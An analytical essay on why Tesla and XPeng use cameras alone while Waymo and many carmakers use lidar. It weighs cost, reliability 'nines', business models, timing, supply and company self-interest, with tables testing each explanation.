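Tesla made its fullest public argument against lidar on April 22, 2019, at an investor presentation in Palo Alto that it called Autonomy Day. Musk began with the economics, calling lidar "a fool's errand" and comparing a car with several lidars to a body with several appendixes, all expensive and none useful. He told the audience that lidar did make sense for SpaceX, his rocket company, which had built its own to guide a capsule to the space station.

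Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the technical argument. He pointed out that the guests had driven to the event by sight, without lasers. Signs, traffic lights and lane markings are designed for human vision, so he thought camera images contain everything needed to drive. He called lidar a crutch because, in his view, it gives a team quick early results and a false sense of progress.

At the prices of the time, the economic half of the explanation was very strong. Miller puts the sensors and computers on a 2019 Waymo at more than $100,000 and Tesla's at perhaps $2,000. A gap of $98,000 comes to 52 cents a mile when spread over five years of taxi driving at 10 per cent interest. For a carmaker, the same gap was more than twice the price of a Model 3.

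Tesla now relies on the technical half of the argument, which does not depend on prices. In February 2026 Elluswamy, Karpathy's successor, said that cameras already capture enough information and that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", in remarks quoted by Finviz. If that is right, the cars Tesla has sold since 2016 lack only software and perhaps a faster computer. Otherwise they lack a sensor, and Tesla's old promise becomes much more expensive to keep.

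### Dolgov's answer in 2026

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered the technical argument in a talk at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator. The video is titled *The Demo Is Only 1% of the Work*, and Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) and CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quote it at length. Dolgov never named Tesla. He accepted Karpathy's starting point that people drive with their eyes, so cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for a car that roughly matches a human. But for a driverless car that is much safer than a person, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

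Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Dolgov said that each extra nine takes about ten times as much work as the one before. By that rule, the last nine takes about 90 per cent of all the work, and a team that still lacks two nines has done only 1 per cent of it. Karpathy has drawn a similar lesson from a half-hour drive around Palo Alto in 2013, in a car that needed no help (Electrek, 2025). He concluded that self-driving was imminent, but twelve years later he said the problem was still unsolved.

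A company could therefore pick the technology that improves fastest at the start and find out years later that it can't improve enough. Suppose one system can keep improving without limit, while the other's poor sensing makes it fail once every million miles however good its software becomes. The table shows how far each drives between failures.

| Improvement in software | No sensing limit | Sensing fails once in a million miles |
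|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 miles | 9,900 miles |
| 10 times better | 100,000 miles | 91,000 miles |
| 100 times better | 1 million miles | 500,000 miles |
| 1,000 times better | 10 million miles | 909,000 miles |

The two systems look almost the same until they are already quite good, so Tesla's rapid progress is weak evidence against Dolgov. His curve is equally hard to confirm, because nobody outside Tesla knows where its system's limit lies or whether that limit is below the standard a taxi needs.

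Dolgov mostly showed scenes that a camera missed and lidar caught, such as children chasing dogs across an unlit street. He also showed a Waymo with a tree branch stuck on one of its sensors. The wipers couldn't remove it, and the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Better software can't recover a view that a covered lens never captured, though it might recover something from a faint image, so the branch is stronger evidence than the dark street. But a car with overlapping cameras might also have reached the depot, and Waymo chose the examples.

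His talk also leaves open how safe a driverless car has to be. About three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, so a car that saw only as well as a person but never drank would be safer than the average driver. Waymo aims much higher. By its own figures, which Electrek reports, its cars had 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles. A regulator who requires cars to be only somewhat safer than people has much less reason to insist on lidar than one who requires every company to match Waymo's record.

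### Who gains from each answer

Dolgov says cameras are enough for the product Waymo doesn't sell, but not for the one it does. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the safety standards Waymo urges on regulators also favour the company with the longest record. Waymo has become blunter about the limits of cameras as Tesla has become a closer competitor. In August 2025, when Tesla had a dozen or so supervised taxis in Austin, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, would not give Fortune (2025) a direct verdict on camera-only cars. A year later Waymo wrote that cameras "aren't enough". By then it had driven many more miles, but it also had a rival operating without safety drivers.

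Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's trained models perceived their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Karpathy said that Tesla had run the same kind of comparison and found little difference. Each result supports what the company had already built, and neither company has published its data. Both could still be right, because Tesla was testing a crude radar for a car with a driver, while Waymo was testing lidar and a much better radar for a car without one. A system designed around lidar will also tend to do badly without it.

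Lidar makers have the clearest interest in the choice of sensors, since they earn more with every car that carries their product. Hesai's David Li told Reuters in 2024 that price kept lidar out of cheaper cars. Li agrees with Musk's 2019 claim that lidar was expensive, but not with his claim that it was unnecessary. Hesai sells to both carmakers and robotaxi companies, so it has little stake in whether selling cars or selling rides proves the better business.

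### A software problem and a hardware problem

In No Priors' *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy* (2024), a podcast episode released that September, after he had left Tesla, Karpathy said that Tesla had a software problem and Waymo a hardware problem. He thought Tesla was ahead, despite appearances, because software problems are easier and its cars were already on the road around the world. He also pointed out that Tesla does use expensive sensors, but only on the cars that help train its networks.

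The contrast helps explain why each company tolerates its own weakness. Tesla can fix software in millions of cars overnight, so it sells an unfinished product and improves it after the sale. Waymo has to buy or build every car it adds, but it can charge for each car's first ride.

The contrast has become less sharp since 2024. Tesla turned out to have a hardware problem too, because the computers in about 4 million of its cars are too weak for unsupervised driving. It also improved its software enough to run taxis without drivers in parts of Texas and Florida.

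The size of Waymo's remaining hardware cost disadvantage is uncertain. Morgan Stanley puts a complete Ojai at $125,000, about $100,000 more than a Cybercab might cost to build, or 53 cents a mile. Electrek reports, without naming its source, that Waymo is close to $60,000 for the car and all its equipment, and it puts Tesla's remaining advantage at about $20,000, or 11 cents a mile. Tesla's advantage could decide a price war at 53 cents a mile but might not at 11 cents.

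### What the way of earning money predicts

If the way a company earns revenue determines which sensors it uses, three testable predictions follow. Companies that sell cars should leave lidar out while it is expensive, companies that sell rides should use it anyway, and carmakers should adopt it as the price falls.

The claim that business models explain sensor choice fit the evidence very well when lidar was expensive. Waymo and its early rivals in driverless cars all used lidar, while almost no private cars did. Audi's 2017 A8 was an exception, with a small lidar for a planned eyes-off mode.

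The record since then is much more mixed.

| Company and product | Source of revenue | Prediction | What the company did | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Zoox and Baidu taxis | Rides | Lidar | Lidar | Yes |
| Tesla taxis | Rides, some car sales | Lidar | Cameras only | No |
| XPeng taxis | Sales to fleet operators, services, commission | Unclear | Cameras only | Unclear |
| Tesla private cars | Car sales and FSD | None at first, then one cheap lidar | None | Only at first |
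| BYD | Car sales | Lidar on expensive cars first | Lidar on expensive cars first | Yes |
| Li Auto and Xiaomi | Car sales | Lidar once cheap | Lidar on every version of main models | Yes |
| Rivian | Car sales and software | Lidar once cheap | Lidar planned for 2027 | Yes |
| GM | Car sales and subscriptions | Lidar once cheap | Lidar planned for 2028 | Yes |
| XPeng private cars | Car sales | Lidar kept as prices fall | Fitted in 2021, dropped from 2024 | No |
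| Mercedes-Benz | Car sales and subscriptions | Lidar once cheap | Fitted in 2022, dropped in 2026 | No |
| Volvo | Car sales | Lidar once cheap | Fitted in 2024, dropped in 2025 | No |

If each company's product is counted separately, the claim is right in eight of fourteen cases and clearly wrong in four. With lidar at $200, the claim predicts lidar for nearly every company, and someone who knew nothing about business models could have got the same eight right by guessing "lidar" every time. The claim explained a great deal when lidar cost thousands of dollars, but it explains much less now.

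Falling prices did bring in buyers. By rough estimates for China, carmakers were fitting lidar to cars at about twice the 2024 yearly rate by early 2026, while the price roughly halved. But XPeng, Mercedes and Volvo gave up lidar during the same fall in prices, so price does not explain their decisions. Mercedes is the most instructive case because the company, the kind of buyer and the method of charging all stayed much the same when it dropped lidar and went back from Level 3 to Level 2. The difference was that the driver, rather than the car, now had to watch the road while the system was on.

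Mobileye's range follows the same pattern, with cameras for driver assistance and lidar for eyes-off and driverless systems. Dolgov likewise accepts cameras alone for driver assistance but not for driverless cars. On this reading, a company's business model affects its sensors mainly by determining which level of automation it needs first. A ride company earns little until it can remove the driver, whereas a carmaker can charge for Level 2 for years. The pattern does not hold for Chinese carmakers, which fit lidar to Level 2 cars because buyers compare specification sheets.

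### The two camera-only taxis

Robotaxis without lidar are the hardest cases for the business-model explanation, because both their revenue and their level of automation favour fitting it. The two cases are Tesla's robotaxi and XPeng's, which has neither lidar nor detailed maps. XPeng built its first production robotaxi in May 2026. According to XPENG (2026), the system responds in under 80 milliseconds, and the company aims to run it without an on-site safety officer by early 2027. In October, Guangzhou approved a citywide demonstration service, for which passengers need an invitation code (Monika, 2026). XPeng has chosen cameras for a driverless taxi but has not yet shown that they work without a person in attendance.

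XPeng also expects to earn money differently from Waymo. It wants local partners to run the fleets, and it would sell them vehicles and technical services and take a commission. A company that sells taxis has some reason to keep their price low, though its partners will want whatever sensors the taxis need to keep making money.

XPeng and Tesla both base their taxis on cars they sell. XPeng built its robotaxi on the GX, a luxury model that owners drive themselves. Testing the same hardware in customers' cars first saves time and money, according to New Mobility News' *Xpeng rolls first series-produced robotaxi off the line* (2026). Tesla's first taxis were adapted Model Ys, and the Cybercab is also for sale. Klender (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that buyers in Austin can expect theirs this month, after paying a nonrefundable $1,000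 deposit.

Sharing software can save far more than a sensor costs. If a version of FSD with lidar, used only in taxis, needed the same team as before, 100 engineers at $300,000 each, it would cost $30 million a year. Spread over Tesla's 1,300 taxis, that comes to $23,000 a car, compared with $53 a year for the lidar. With 100,000 taxis, the engineers would cost only $300 a car, which an extra hour of night service would easily cover. A Tesla fleet of that size without lidar would therefore be much better evidence than the current fleet that the company believes it doesn't need the sensor.

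So the business model may explain even Tesla's taxis, if that means the model of the company's main business and not of its taxi service. That version of the claim is easier to defend partly because it was made to fit facts already known, and it still has counterexamples. GM sold private cars without lidar while Cruise, which it owned, ran taxis with it. Mobileye's robotaxi platform reuses the cameras and camera software from its cheap driver-assistance systems but adds lidar and radar. Sharing hardware with private cars makes a camera-only taxi cheaper, but the carmaker still has to believe that cameras alone will work.

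### Other explanations

Tesla believed cars could drive themselves without lidar before it made its promise to customers, though it formed that belief when no carmaker could have afforded lidar. XPeng's belief is more recent and harder to attribute to habit, because the company had sold cars with lidar for three years before changing its mind. Its stated reason, that the car responds faster without lidar, is weak unless its cameras detect hazards almost as far away as lidar does.

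Musk's preference for fewer parts also helps explain Tesla's choice. Miller connects the camera decision with his maxim that "the best part is no part", which also led Tesla to replace dashboard buttons with a touchscreen. Javier Verdura, formerly Tesla's director of product design, recalled that the worst reason anyone could give for a design was that another carmaker did it that way. Unlike revenue, this approach to design explains why Tesla dropped the cheap ultrasonic sensors even though parking features that customers had paid for depended on them.

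In March 2023 the Washington Post reported, based on interviews with former employees, that the plan to drop radar alarmed some Tesla engineers, who asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of it. Musk overruled them. If the account is right, Tesla's engineers disagreed about sensors and the founder's view prevailed. But a founder's commitment can't fully explain camera-only cars, since XPeng's management reversed its position.

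The date of the decision matters a lot for carmakers. Rivian resembles Tesla in most relevant ways. It sells electric cars in America, charges separately for driving software and learns from its customers' driving. But Tesla settled on cameras when a suitable lidar cost thousands of dollars, while Rivian chose lidar in 2025, when it cost a few hundred. A Slashdot commenter on *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* argued that Tesla would have done the same if lidar had been this cheap in 2016, and that it is now committed to cameras because of its ten million existing cars. Nobody can test that, but the comparison with Rivian makes it plausible.

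The comparison is limited because Rivian is much smaller, never promised early buyers that their cars would drive themselves, and has yet to deliver an R2 with lidar to a customer. In *Rivian Doesn't Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, Castillo (2026), who owns two Rivians, thinks that cameras have improved enough for the company to drop lidar. If it did, Rivian would move from the "yes" rows of the table to the "no" rows without having sold a car with lidar. The date explains less for ride companies. Argo AI started in 2016, the year Tesla chose cameras, but it chose lidar.

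Access to data is harder to separate from the business model, because Tesla gets its data by selling cars. In 2019 Waymo had about 10 million miles, roughly a hundredth of Tesla's total. But a large fleet does not by itself lead a company to choose cameras over lidar. BYD has more than 4 million cars with driver assistance on the road and puts lidar on its better ones, while XPeng has far fewer cars and uses no lidar.

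Lidar supply mostly explains differences between countries. Chinese carmakers can choose between two large, cheap domestic suppliers, while American carmakers face the risk that Washington will ban both. Volvo's change of course was partly due to the troubles of Luminar, its only lidar supplier. Supply does little to explain the choices of Waymo, which designs its own lidar, or XPeng, which dropped lidar even though it could buy from Hesai and RoboSense at home.

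### Interest and belief

Most of the people quoted in this dispute work for a company that gains if they are right. That is a reason to give their statements little weight, but not to think them false. The odds rule for combining camera and lidar reports also applies to company statements, so a statement is weak evidence if the company would have made it whether or not it was true.

Suppose Tesla would certainly say that cameras are enough if they were, and would say so nine times out of ten even if they weren't. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability that cameras are enough at about 53 per cent. Waymo's statement that cameras are not enough, discounted in the same way, brings the figure back to about 50. The two statements therefore leave the question roughly where it was, and a company's interest in its claim is not evidence that the other company is right.

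A company's financial interest can also make it better informed. Waymo pays for its own crashes, so it has good reason to find out what its sensors miss. Tesla has had more reason than anyone to learn how much cameras can do.

Statements that hurt the speaker would carry more weight, but there are few of them. Dolgov conceded that more sensors make a system more complex, a concession that did him no harm. Rivian's James Philbin said that drivers would notice no difference for some time between cars with and without lidar. Rivian was about to adopt lidar, but it was also about to start selling R2s without it, so his statement suited the company. Musk's admission about Hardware 3 did go against Tesla's interest, but it concerned computers rather than sensors.

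Choices that companies make at their own expense are more informative. XPeng dropped lidar in a market where buyers look for it. At early 2025 prices, leaving out two lidars saved 5,400 yuan per car. If XPeng earns a gross margin of 15 per cent on a P7+, or 28,000 yuan, that paid off unless it drove away about 19 per cent of buyers. At 2026 prices, leaving out one lidar pays off only if it drives away fewer than 4 per cent. XPeng has stuck with cameras as the saving shrank, which suggests that it believes in them. But it also hopes to charge for software and sell its chips to other carmakers, so it may have other reasons.

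Waymo's behaviour is evidence against the business-model explanation. Its engineers cut 17 sensors between the Jaguar and the Ojai, but only one was a lidar. If they privately thought cameras were enough, they would have a financial reason to remove the remaining four lidars, though Waymo would then lose an advantage with regulators and nervous passengers.

Internal company documents, especially their dates, would settle more than any of this. If Tesla compared its cars with and without radar, found that those without it did as well, and only then dropped radar, its engineers' belief came first. If Tesla ordered radar removed during the chip shortage and ran the tests afterward, the tests look more like a justification. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions about radar could show the order of events, if the agency publishes them.

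Accounts from former engineers are of limited help because they conflict. Karpathy, who led the vision team, remembers a comparison that showed little loss. The Washington Post's anonymous sources remember a warning that Musk ignored. Karpathy was defending his own work, and former employees may have grievances. Both accounts could also be true, if the average results were close and the objectors were worried about rare cases such as glare or a wet lens. Waymo's comparison needs the same scrutiny, and no regulator has asked for it.
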